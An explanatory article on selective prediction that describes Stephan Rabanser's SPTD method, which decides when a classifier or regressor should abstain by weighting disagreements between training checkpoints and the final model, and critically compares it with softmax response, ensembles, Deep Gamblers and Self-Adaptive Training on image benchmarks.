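# Selective prediction via training dynamics: Stephan Rabanser's method for deciding when a model should abstain

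## When a model should decline to answer, and the earlier ways of deciding

Selective prediction lets a machine learning model abstain on some inputs so that it errs less often on the rest. A program that labels tumours as benign or malignant can pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist, and a lender's model can leave an unusual application to a human analyst. The idea goes back to work by Chow in 1957. When the model's outputs are classes, such as "cat" and "dog", researchers call the technique selective classification.

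Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics (SPTD) is one method for deciding when a model should abstain. The computer scientist Stephan Rabanser developed it with colleagues from 2022 onwards, and Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025) published its current form in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*. A neural network learns in many small steps, and engineers usually save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. SPTD compares the finished model's prediction for an input with the checkpoints' predictions, and abstains if checkpoints from late in training still disagree too much with the final prediction. Unlike most earlier methods, it requires no change to the network or its training.

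### The predictor, the score and the threshold

A selective predictor has three parts. The predictor f gives an answer f(x) for an input x. The score g gives a number g(x) that should be high when the answer is unreliable. The threshold τ (the Greek letter tau) is the cut-off between answering and abstaining. In the notation of the 2025 paper, the system returns

f(x) if g(x) ≤ τ, and ⊥ otherwise,

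where ⊥ means "no answer". The direction of the inequality is a convention. Many papers use a confidence score, which is high for reliable answers, and their models answer when the score is above the threshold. Reversing the sign of the score turns one version into the other.

Two quantities describe how well such a system does. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Some papers instead report selective risk, the error rate on the answered inputs. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, raises selective accuracy. Plotting selective accuracy at every level of coverage gives the accuracy-coverage curve, which lets researchers compare methods without choosing one threshold.

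Anyone who deploys the system has to choose a cut-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, recommend choosing it on held-out inputs, which need no labels. To answer 75% of inputs, put the cut-off where 75% of the held-out scores fall on the answering side. Choosing it on the training data gives the wrong coverage. When they did this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they aimed to answer 75% of inputs, but with a common confidence score the network answered only 64% of new images, presumably because it was more confident about the images it had learned from.

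One can also use labelled held-out data to choose a threshold that caps the error rate. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave a procedure for doing this with an already trained network, which guarantees the cap with a probability the user chooses.

### Why ranking matters

If a classifier makes ten predictions and gets eight right, its accuracy at full coverage is 80% whatever score it uses. Three scores might rank those predictions differently, from most to least reliable. Score A puts the two errors last, score B puts them fourth and ninth, and score C puts them first and second. As the model abstains on more of the lowest-ranked predictions, its selective accuracy changes as follows.

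| Coverage | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ten answers) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% (nine answers) | 89% | 78% | 78% |
| 80% (eight answers) | 100% | 88% | 75% |
| 50% (five answers) | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 30% (three answers) | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Score A is perfect because two abstentions remove both errors. Score B is closer to how real scores behave. Its first abstention removes a correct answer, so accuracy falls before it rises. Under score C, every abstention lowers accuracy. With a score that ordered the predictions at random, the model would give fewer answers and its accuracy would stay at 80% on average.

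This table depends only on the order of the scores, not their sizes. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) notes that the accuracy-coverage curve depends only on the relative ranking of the inputs. Ranking therefore differs from calibration, which means that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. An engineer can often repair calibration by rescaling all the confidences, but the table stays the same if the rescaling keeps their order.

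Good ranking is also different from high overall accuracy. A second classifier might get nine of ten right but rank its single error as its most reliable answer. At full coverage it beats the first classifier, 90% to 80%. At 80% coverage it gets seven of eight right, or 88%, while the first classifier with score A gets all eight. Comparisons of methods that retrain the network can therefore mislead, because a method can raise the whole curve by producing a better predictor, even if its score is no better at finding errors.

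### Scores from an ordinary network

If the true class probabilities were known, Chow's rule would determine when a model should abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and r for an abstention. When the most likely class has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model should answer whenever 1 − p is no greater than r. If r is 0.2, it should answer when p is at least 0.8. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), presents this rule among the foundations of the field. A trained network supplies only estimates of p, and the methods below differ in how they get a usable substitute.

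Softmax response uses the network's own output to estimate its confidence. The last layer of a typical classifier, the softmax, turns raw outputs into one positive number for each class, and these numbers add up to 1. The model abstains when the largest of them is low. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this the most popular technique, and it needs no extra computation. However, networks can be overconfident, putting a very high number on one class for an image that is ambiguous or that nobody could recognise. Geifman and El-Yaniv argued in 2017 that the numbers don't have to be true probabilities as long as they rank the inputs sensibly. That argument is reasonable, but it fails if the inputs the network is overconfident about are the ones it gets wrong.

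Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few of them. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time. If the outputs vary a lot, the model abstains. The extra computation does not always reduce error. In their 2017 experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv found about 10% error at 60% coverage with softmax response and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout.

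To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the whole network several times from different random starting points. They then average the models' predicted probabilities and apply softmax response to the average. When the models predict different classes, the highest average probability drops. Rabanser counts ensembles among the most successful ways to measure uncertainty. They generally improve with more models, but each added model requires another full training run.

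### Networks that learn to abstain

The other three methods build abstention into training itself, by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

SelectiveNet splits the end of the network into three branches, or heads. One predicts the class and one decides whether to answer. The user picks a target coverage in advance, and the loss counts errors only on the inputs that the network accepts, with a penalty if it accepts too few. The third head predicts the class of every training example. Without it, training would neglect the rejected examples too early, before the network had learned basic features. Geifman and El-Yaniv justify specialising in the accepted inputs by comparing the task to an exam where students choose five of ten questions, each on a different topic. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. The drawback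 is that each target coverage needs its own network.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoid that price by adding one output, "abstain", to the usual list of classes and treating the prediction as a bet. The model spreads its money over the classes and may hold some back. Money on the right class pays o times the stake, money on the wrong classes is lost, and money in reserve keeps its value. Training maximises the logarithm of what the model has left:

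log(o × stake on the right class + reserve).

The payoff o must lie between 1 and the number of classes. Below that range the model would never bet, and above it the model would always bet everything. With a payoff of 2, a model that gives its most likely class a 90% chance does best to bet 80% of its money and keep 20%. At a 60% chance, it does best to bet 20% and keep 80%. The share it keeps serves as the rejection score.

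Liu and colleagues concede that anyone could compute the ideal reserve from an ordinary network's probabilities without the new loss. They argue that the loss helps because a network trained with it learns better internal representations.

Self-Adaptive Training also adds an "abstain" output, but it tells the network more directly which examples are doubtful. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, first devised the technique for training data with wrong labels. After an initial period of normal training, the procedure keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training example. Call t the average probability that the network has given to the example's labelled class. The loss is then

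−[t × log(probability of the labelled class) + (1 − t) × log(probability of "abstain")].

An example with t at 0.95 trains the network almost as usual, while one with t at 0.3 puts 70% of the weight on pushing the network towards abstaining. Huang and colleagues credit this use of past predictions for their improvement over Deep Gamblers. It also makes Self-Adaptive Training the most similar of these methods to SPTD, since both use the history of training. Self-Adaptive Training records that history for the training examples and feeds it back into the loss during training, whereas SPTD uses it after training, for new inputs.

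The demands of the six methods compare as follows.

| Method | Change to the network | Change to training | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | None | None | One pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Needs dropout layers | None beyond dropout | Up to hundreds of passes |
| Deep ensemble | None | Several full runs | One pass per model |
| SelectiveNet | Two extra heads | New loss, and a new run for each target coverage | One pass |
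| Deep Gamblers | One extra output | New loss, with a payoff to tune | One pass |
| Self-Adaptive Training | One extra output | New loss, with a running record of predictions | One pass |

### When the model already exists

Somebody with a finished classifier can use only two of the six methods in that table without more training. Softmax response works on nearly any such model, and Monte Carlo dropout works if the network has dropout layers.

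Rabanser and colleagues give several reasons why that can be impossible in practice. Retraining a large model may cost too much. The organisation may have lost access to the data, for example if it trained on hospital records under an agreement that has since ended. The model may also already use a loss modified for an unrelated purpose, and nobody knows how a second modification for abstention would interact with the first.

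These are good reasons to want a method that works after training, though they matter less to a team that is building a new model and can choose its loss freely. They are unrelated to how well any such method ranks errors. SPTD also requires checkpoints saved during training. Saving them is common, especially on shared computing clusters where a job may stop without warning, but a user who downloads only a model's final weights cannot apply the method.

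### Rabanser and the three versions of the method

Rabanser did this work as a doctoral student at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute, advised by Nicolas Papernot. His thesis covers methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and ways a dishonest operator could abuse them. Its stated aim is to build systems that predict accurately and abstain when they should. He has since moved to Princeton University, where he gave a talk in February 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, on whether AI agents behave consistently and can detect when they are likely to be wrong.

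The method has had three names. Rabanser, Anvith Thudi, Kimia Hamidieh, Adam Dziedzic and Papernot first called it NNTD, for neural network training dynamics, in their May 2022 preprint *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*. This version handled only classification, and the model answered when the score was above the threshold, the reverse of the later rule.

*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) introduced the method's second name, SCTD (Selective Classification Training Dynamics), and credited the method to the 2022 preprint. The paper studies abstention in models trained with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. Engineers usually obtain this guarantee by adding noise during training.

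The method is called SPTD in the version published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2025. Three researchers from the telecommunications company Ericsson, Israfil Bahceci, Akram Bin Sediq and Hamza Sokun, had joined the original five. The change from "classification" to "prediction" in the title reflects the method's extension to regression (predicting a number) and time series forecasting. In 2022 the researchers claimed that NNTD matched the best existing results, and in 2025 they claimed that SPTD beat them.

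## How disagreement between checkpoints becomes a score, and why it might reveal errors

SPTD scores an input by adding up the disagreements between saved checkpoints and the final model, with more weight on late disagreements. In the 2025 paper, Rabanser and colleagues describe the procedure for a classifier with T checkpoints, the last of which is the final model.

1. Run the input x through all T checkpoints and note which class each one predicts.
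2. For each checkpoint t, set the label disagreement a_t to 1 if its class differs from the final model's class, and to 0 if the two match.
3. Multiply each a_t by the weight (t/T)^k and add up the results: g(x) = Σ (t/T)^k · a_t.
4. If g(x) ≤ τ, give the final model's answer. Otherwise abstain.

The user picks the number k, which sets how steeply the weights rise. With k = 0, every disagreement counts equally. The procedure doesn't require the true label, so it works on new inputs.

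Suppose training left ten checkpoints and k is 2. The weights run from 0.01 for checkpoint 1 to 0.81 for checkpoint 9. For one photograph, checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 predict "dog" and all later ones predict "cat", so the score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. For another photograph, only checkpoints 8 and 9 predict "dog", so the score is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the model answers "cat" for the first photograph and abstains on the second. A plain count of disagreements would give the first photograph the higher score, three against two.

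The score has no fixed scale. In this example it cannot exceed 2.85, while the 2025 experiments, which saved hundreds or thousands of checkpoints, produced scores in the hundreds. Engineers therefore can't use one model's threshold to set another's. Rabanser and colleagues found that k worked best between 1 and 3, and that raising it too far lowered accuracy at medium coverage. They used 2 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-category counterpart, CIFAR-100, and 3 for Food101, a set of photographs of dishes. For Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, they used 5, which is outside the range they recommend.

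### Predicting numbers

When a model predicts a number, two checkpoints almost never agree exactly, so SPTD measures disagreement as the distance between a checkpoint's prediction and the final one, a_t = |f_t(x) − f_T(x)|. The rest of the procedure stays the same. If the final model predicts a house price of $300,000 and checkpoint 8 of 10 predicted $310,000, that checkpoint adds 0.64 × 10,000 = 6,400 to the score.

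A time series model predicts several future values at once, such as demand for each of the next 24 hours. SPTD computes the distance for each hour, weights it in the same way and adds up the results. The formula does not rescale the distances, so the same series gets a higher score when it is expressed in units that give larger numbers.

Rabanser and colleagues also tried measuring the distance from the average of the last several checkpoints, in case the final model was a noisy reference point. The results were statistically indistinguishable.

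### Why a weighted sum

The sum replaced two earlier scores. The simplest uses only the last checkpoint that disagreed with the final model, and the model abstains if that disagreement came too late in training. The timing of this disagreement depends partly on chance, because training processes the data in small random batches. With a different order of batches, the last disagreement for the same input could come much earlier or later.

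In the 2022 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues therefore preferred an average over all the disagreements:

s_avg = Σ v_t · a_t / Σ a_t, with v_t = 1 − t^k and k = 0.05.

Here t must be the fraction of training completed, because otherwise the weights would be zero or negative. The weights fall over time, so a low average indicates late disagreement. The table shows the three scores for four inputs, again with ten checkpoints.

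| Checkpoints that disagree | Last disagreement | 2022 average (low = unreliable) | 2025 sum, k = 2 (high = unreliable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.081 | 0.14 |
| 8, 9 | 9 | 0.008 | 1.45 |
| 9 only | 9 | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| 1 to 9 | 9 | 0.043 | 2.85 |

The last-disagreement score cannot separate the bottom three rows. The 2022 average can, but it puts the input with a single disagreement at checkpoint 9 below the one on which every earlier checkpoint disagreed. Dividing by the number of disagreements discards that count, which the 2025 sum keeps. In experiments, both the 2022 average and the 2025 sum consistently beat the last-disagreement score.

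Several other scores did worse than the sum, including the number of times the prediction changed from one checkpoint to the next, how much the model's confidence varied during training, and the gap between its two most likely classes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that continuous measures like the last two are noisy proxies, and that a change of predicted class is the most direct sign of a possible error.

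### From easy examples to reliable answers

The main argument for SPTD in the 2025 paper starts from research on which training examples are difficult for a network to learn. Rabanser and colleagues draw on a 2020 finding by Jiang and colleagues that networks learn difficult examples later in training. In 2018, Toneva and colleagues had measured difficulty by "forgetting events", in which a network misclassifies an example it had previously classified correctly. So a network's predictions on easy training examples tend to stop changing early.

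That research was about training examples, for which the researchers knew the correct labels. SPTD needs a similar pattern to hold for new inputs. Nobody knows the correct labels for those, so instead of checking whether a checkpoint was right, SPTD checks whether it agreed with the final model.

To test whether the pattern carries over, Rabanser and colleagues divided the training images and the test images (which were kept out of training) into those the final model got right and those it got wrong. They then plotted how often each checkpoint disagreed with the final model in each group. For images the model got right, disagreement fell towards zero, more slowly on harder datasets, and followed much the same course for training and test images. For images it got wrong, disagreement stayed high for much longer. Every curve has to reach zero at the end, because the final model agrees with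 itself, but the difference in timing is good evidence that late disagreement is more common among errors. The curves are group averages, though, so they don't show how many individual errors settled early.

To illustrate what the checkpoints add to softmax response, Rabanser and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each of two round clouds centred at (a, 0) and (−a, 0), and trained a linear classifier to tell the clouds apart. With a = 5, the clouds are far apart, the boundary is stable, and both softmax response and SPTD work. As a shrinks, the clouds overlap and the boundary shifts considerably between training steps. The final classifier is still very confident across most of the plane, while SPTD flags a large area as uncertain.

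The example shows that softmax response can be overconfident, but it is weaker evidence that softmax response ranks points badly, and abstention depends on the ranking. For a linear classifier with two classes, softmax response ranks points by their distance from the boundary. With these two clouds, that ranking is ideal if the boundary is in the right place, even when the confidence is exaggerated. SPTD can improve on it only where the final boundary is slightly wrong. When a = 0, the clouds coincide, so every prediction is no better than chance and no ranking helps.

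The last step of the argument is to infer that the final model is likely to be wrong on difficult inputs. We can expect this to hold for inputs on which late checkpoints disagree with the final model, because late checkpoints are about as accurate as it is. Suppose a checkpoint is exactly as accurate as the final model, and the two disagree on 100 inputs. At most one of them is right on each of those inputs. They are right equally often overall and on the inputs where they agree, so they must also be right equally often on the 100. The final model is therefore right on at most 50 of them. An early checkpoint is much less accurate, so most of its disagreements with the final model may be its own mistakes. This justifies giving late disagreements more weight, but it doesn't show that (t/T)^k is the right formula.

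In the 2022 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues tested how much the early checkpoints contribute. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.64% with all checkpoints and 0.79% with only the last tenth of them. The small difference suggests that late disagreements carry most of the information. However, the reported error at full coverage also rose, from 6.07% to 6.20%. The choice of checkpoints for the score cannot affect that figure, so something else may have changed between the runs.

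None of this implies that an input is safe when the checkpoints agree. The 2022 preprint concedes two kinds of exception:

- **A wrong answer that settles early.** If all the photographs of wolves in the training data had snow in them, a network might classify a husky in snow as a wolf from the first checkpoint to the last. The score is 0, the lowest possible, so the model answers at any threshold that lets it answer at all.
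- **A right answer that never settles.** The final model may be correct about an input on which its checkpoints kept changing their prediction. SPTD then abstains for no benefit.

For a user who relies on abstention for safety, the first exception is worse, because nothing marks the answer as doubtful.

### The argument from forging

The 2022 preprint justified the method differently, and the 2025 paper keeps that justification as additional support. The justification comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied forging, their term for replacing the batches from one dataset with batches from another that produce the same training steps, and so the same checkpoints. They proved that such pairs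 of datasets exist for ordinary training with random batches. Anvith Thudi, who also co-wrote the SPTD papers, supplied the formal link between the two ideas.

Rabanser and colleagues reason that if training on another dataset could have produced the same model, the model should usually be right about the points in that dataset too. Their 2022 preprint shortens this to "optimized = correct (often)". Deciding whether to answer would then mean checking whether the input could have been among the training data. Searching for batches that reproduce a training step is slow, and a failed search doesn't rule the input out, so they instead check whether the input's record of disagreements looks like that of a training point.

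The later paper *The Measure of Deception* (2025) found that forging is technically possible but requires easily identified anomalies in the data, which suggests that literal forging is rarer than this account implies. The finding doesn't affect SPTD's results, since SPTD doesn't forge anything, but it makes forging a less natural explanation of why a model is right about ordinary new inputs.

The formal part is Lemma 1. Take a random training point, and let e_t be the chance that checkpoint t disagrees with the final model on it. Let v_t be the variance of that outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For an input x with disagreements a_1 to a_T, the lemma states that the probability that x belongs to the training set is at most the smallest value of

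v_t / |a_t − e_t|²

over all checkpoints where a_t differs from e_t. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a random quantity lies at least a distance d from its mean with a probability of at most its variance divided by d². Here d is |a_t − e_t|. A full record of disagreements can't be more probable than any single entry in it, so the smallest of the bounds applies.

The proof bounds the chance that a training point has this record, but the lemma is about the chance that an input with this record is a training point. Even if only 1% of training points have a certain record, an input with that record could still be very likely to be a training point, because the record could be even rarer among other inputs.

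Since a_t can only be 0 or 1, the chance that checkpoint t disagrees on a random training point is exactly e_t, so Chebyshev's inequality is also unnecessary here. If e_t is 0.05, the exact chance is 5%. The lemma uses the variance, e_t(1 − e_t), and gives a slightly looser bound of 0.0475/0.9025, or 5.3%.

To turn the lemma into a usable score, Rabanser and colleagues assume that e_t is 0 at every checkpoint, which reduces the bound to v_t. Taken literally, this assumption contradicts itself, because if no training point ever disagrees, the variance is also 0, and the model would have to abstain on every input with even one disagreement. It is less harmful as an approximation, because v_t is close to e_t when e_t is small. When they put estimates of e_t back into the 2022 scores, the results did not improve.

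Even with these repairs, the lemma supports only the last-disagreement score, because the variance falls during training and the smallest bound therefore comes from the latest disagreement. Summing all the disagreements is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it does not follow from the lemma. The lemma helps explain where the score came from, and the 2022 preprint contains no formal guarantee of correctness.

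### Whether the two routes lead to the same formula

Under the formulas in Rabanser's thesis, the score derived from forging differs from the algorithm's g, although the 2025 paper states that it "corresponds exactly" to g and the thesis repeats this. The forging score is Σ a_t/v_t, with v_t approximated as 1 − t^k and t again read as the fraction of training completed. Its weights are therefore 1/(1 − (t/T)^k), while the algorithm's are (t/T)^k.

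With ten checkpoints and k = 2, the weights compare as follows.

| Checkpoint | Algorithm: (t/T)² | Forging: 1/(1 − (t/T)²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 5.26 |

Both columns rise, but they can rank inputs differently. With the algorithm's weights, an input with disagreements at checkpoints 1 to 5 scores 0.55, and one with a single disagreement at checkpoint 9 scores 0.81. With the forging weights, the scores are 5.67 and 5.26, so the order reverses. This happens because the forging weight 1/(1 − u) equals 1 + u + u² + …, so the forging score includes the number of disagreements as well as the algorithm's score.

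The later approximation of v_t also doesn't fit the variance Rabanser and colleagues observed, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. The 2022 weights, with k below 1, have that shape. The 2025 paper and the thesis keep the observation but require k to be at least 1. At k = 1 the formula gives a straight line, and above 1 it falls slowly at first and steeply at the end. The forging argument and the algorithm therefore match only on the general point that later disagreements should count for more.

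### Disagreement as a sign of several plausible models

The thesis adds a third argument, from Bayesian statistics. Many networks can fit the same training data about equally well. A Bayesian describes them with a posterior, a probability distribution over networks given the data, and treats an answer as uncertain if networks drawn from the posterior give different predictions. Some researchers regard the networks produced during ordinary training as approximate draws from the posterior, because the random batches keep moving training from one good fit to another. On that view, Rabanser argues, the variance of f_t(x) − f_T(x) across checkpoints approximates the posterior variance of the prediction, and g estimates a version of this variance that gives more weight to later checkpoints.

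This explains why checkpoints might substitute for an ensemble, but the analogy is loose. The score adds up absolute distances, or 0s and 1s, and neither sum is a variance. Early checkpoints come from a network that has not yet fitted the data, and with k = 2 the first half of training still gets about an eighth of the total weight. In the 2025 image experiments, training halved the step size every 25 passes through the data. Most runs lasted 200 passes, during which the steps shrank to 1/128 of their original size, so late checkpoints may agree partly because the network's parameters were barely changing.

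Rabanser also holds that disagreement captures both uncertainty from having too little data and uncertainty from inputs that are ambiguous however much data there is, but it can miss the second kind. Suppose 60% of the inputs of a certain kind belong to class A and 40% to class B. A network may learn this ratio well and predict A at every late checkpoint. SPTD then gives a low disagreement score to answers that are wrong 40% of the time, while softmax response could abstain because the top probability is only 0.6.

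In his thesis, Rabanser lists several limits of the method. Very large networks, or training schedules that shrink the steps quickly, can produce nearly identical late checkpoints, which weakens the signal. He suggests saving more checkpoints, restarting training with the data in a different order, or adding a few separately trained models. If the data change during training, for instance because easy examples come first, early checkpoints reflect a different task, and their disagreement may have nothing to do with uncertainty. The raw score also isn't a probability, so an engineer who needs probabilistic guarantees has to calibrate it afterwards.

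Another limit is that a single training run usually produces a narrow range of models. Rabanser describes the possible networks as a landscape with several basins, each containing similar networks that fit the data well. The late checkpoints of one run usually lie in the same basin, while the members of a deep ensemble can end up in different ones. If all the networks in a basin make the same mistake, comparing the checkpoints won't reveal it, though comparing the members of an ensemble might.

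## Results against Deep Gamblers, Self-Adaptive Training and deep ensembles

Each version of the method had its own benchmark. The 2022 version roughly tied with Self-Adaptive Training (SAT) and slightly outperformed Deep Gamblers. The 2025 version modestly outperformed a stronger form of SAT and roughly tied with ensembles of ten networks.

### The 2022 benchmark

For the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues trained VGG16 networks, a standard image classifier design from 2014, on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Cats and Dogs. They ran each experiment five times. They compared their method, then called NNTD, with five others that had nearly the same accuracy at full coverage. On CIFAR-10, for instance, all six methods had error rates between 6.06% and 6.13%, so any difference after abstention comes almost entirely from how they rank the images. The table gives the share of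 images that each method could classify with an error rate of about 1%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Cats and Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNTD | 86.4% | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 86.1% | 95.7% | 93.6% |
| Deep Gamblers | 85.5% | 94.8% | 92.6% |
| SelectiveNet | 84.4% | 94.5% | 92.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.9% | 94.1% | 88.6% |
| Softmax response | 79.1% | 93.5% | 86.9% |

The preprint also reports coverage at 2% and 0.5% error, and error at four levels of coverage from 95% down to 70%. That makes 21 comparisons with each method. NNTD beat Deep Gamblers in 19, usually by a small amount. Against SAT it was ahead in ten, behind in ten and level in one, and SAT was slightly ahead at all three error rates on Cats and Dogs. The comparisons overlap, since many are points on the same curve, but they fit the preprint's claim of matching the best existing results.

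Two further experiments in the preprint show larger leads for NNTD, but both need some caution. On CIFAR-10 with a different network, ResNet-32, NNTD answered 79.7% of images at about 1% error, while Deep Gamblers answered only 66.4%. However, the Deep Gamblers network was also worse at full coverage, with 10.81% error against 9.57% for NNTD's. The Deep Gamblers figures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at low error rates are identical to those in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020), so they probably come from that paper rather than new runs.

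The other experiment used ImageNet. At 80% coverage, the error was 18.0% with NNTD, 18.4% with SAT and 21.7% with softmax response. Softmax response did surprisingly poorly, covering only 15% of the images at 10% error, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv had covered 60% at about 10% error with the same score in 2017. Part of NNTD's lead over softmax response on ImageNet may therefore come from a weak baseline.

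### Why Deep Gamblers left the main comparison

The main 2025 benchmark leaves out Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet and Monte Carlo dropout. Rabanser and colleagues explain that earlier studies had already shown that a strengthened form of SAT outperforms all three.

One of those studies, *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), also changed what counts as a fair comparison. It concluded that methods with an added "abstain" output or separate selection head did well because their training produced better classifiers, not because the special outputs were better at choosing which inputs to reject. Using the network's ordinary class scores instead of those outputs improved the results at every level of coverage. Adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions improved them further.

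The strengthened SAT combines these ideas. The network trains with the SAT loss and the extra term, but softmax response decides when it abstains.

Dropping weaker rivals is reasonable, but it leaves the main benchmark without a direct comparison between the 2025 score and Deep Gamblers. The only direct comparison is in an appendix table, which reports AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random right answer as more reliable than a random wrong one. Random scoring gets 0.5 and perfect scoring gets 1. In the labelled version of that table in Rabanser's thesis, SPTD gets 0.938 and Deep Gamblers 0.922 on CIFAR-10, 0.872 and 0.867 on CIFAR-100, and 0.932 and 0.896 on SVHN. Both get 0.986 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

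These numbers are hard to connect to the main benchmark. The appendix doesn't specify which networks produced them, and it reports an average error of 5.3% for softmax response across all levels of coverage on CIFAR-10, while the main results imply about 2%. The table probably describes other, less accurate networks, so it is only rough support for a lead over Deep Gamblers.

### The 2025 benchmark

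For the main comparison, Rabanser and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 and Stanford Cars. They again averaged five runs. The deep ensemble had ten networks. They also combined the ensemble with SPTD by computing the SPTD score for each network and averaging the scores. The table gives selective accuracy in per cent at three of the coverage levels they tested.

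| Dataset and accuracy at full coverage | Coverage | Softmax response | Strengthened SAT | Deep ensemble | SPTD | Ensemble with SPTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (92.9) | 80% | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| | 50% | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| | 10% | 98.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (75.1) | 80% | 82.1 | 82.9 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 85.0 |
| | 50% | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
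| | 10% | 98.1 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Food101 (81.1) | 80% | 87.1 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| | 50% | 97.3 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| | 10% | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Stanford Cars (77.6) | 80% | 87.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| | 50% | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| | 10% | 98.2 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 |

CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so 80% coverage means accepting 8,000 predictions. Of these, 1,432 are wrong with softmax response, 1,368 with SAT, 1,232 with SPTD and 1,224 with the ensemble. Perfect selection would still leave 490 errors, because the network classifies only 7,510 of the 10,000 images correctly. SPTD therefore removes about a fifth of the avoidable errors that softmax response leaves.

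The claim that SPTD outperforms SAT mostly holds. Across nine coverage levels below 100% on four datasets, SPTD is ahead in 30 of 36 comparisons, level in three and behind in three. Its largest lead is 1.7 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 its lead never exceeds 0.3 points.

SAT's three wins are also small:

- **Stanford Cars at 10% coverage**: 98.7% against 98.5%. On about 800 answers, that is a difference of one or two photographs.
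- **Food101 at 30% coverage**: 99.7% against 99.6%.
- **CIFAR-100 at 60% coverage**: 90.3% against 90.1%. This row looks odd. When SPTD goes from 50% to 60% coverage, it gets 68% of the added images right, but from 60% to 70%, where the images should be less reliable, it gets 80% right. The ensemble shows the same reversal. It would be a strange coincidence for two different scores, so the row may contain a mistake.

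Against the ensemble, SPTD is ahead in 13 comparisons, behind in 15 and level in eight. The 2025 paper's description, "performs similarly", is fair. At 80% and 90% coverage, where a system still answers most inputs, the ensemble is ahead in six of eight comparisons. Many of these gaps are one or two tenths of a point, which is too small to show which method is better.

The ensemble with SPTD is best or joint best in 34 of the 36 comparisons. This suggests that checkpoints from one run and networks from separate runs help detect partly different errors. The gain over the plain ensemble is usually under half a point, though it reaches one point on Food101 at 80% coverage.

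### What accuracy alignment adds and removes

Rabanser and colleagues stopped training the better models early, once they matched the worst one's accuracy, so all the methods have the same accuracy at full coverage. They call this accuracy alignment. It addresses the problem Feng and colleagues raised, that a method can win just by training a better classifier.

Averaging ten networks normally improves accuracy as well as ranking, but alignment removes the accuracy gain. Users want that gain, and nobody who had trained ten networks would stop them early to match a single one. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that SPTD ranks answers about as well as an ensemble, but it probably understates how accurate a fully trained ensemble would be at the same coverage.

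Stopping early could also affect some training methods more than others. In a further test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SPTD beat two newer rivals, AUCOC and CCL-SC, at every coverage level below 100%. CCL-SC trains a network to give images of the same class more similar representations. With aligned accuracy, it reached 76.5% on CIFAR-100 at 90% coverage, below the 78.2% of plain softmax response. This may be because CCL-SC helps mainly by making the classifier more accurate, or because it needs its full training to work, but this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

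Comparing two scores on the same network is a cleaner test, because the predictions are identical and only their ranking differs. The researchers did this with a fully trained SAT network, without alignment, and found that SPTD ranked the predictions better than the network's softmax response did. This comparison is the most relevant one for a team that already has a model and its checkpoints.

### A missing rival

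On CIFAR-10, softmax response hardly improves below 70% coverage, and its selective accuracy stays between 98.5% and 98.7% down to 10% coverage. Among the 1,000 images on which the network was most confident, about 13 predictions were wrong, while SPTD's top 1,000 contained practically no errors. The score distributions explain this, because under softmax response the most common score is about the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

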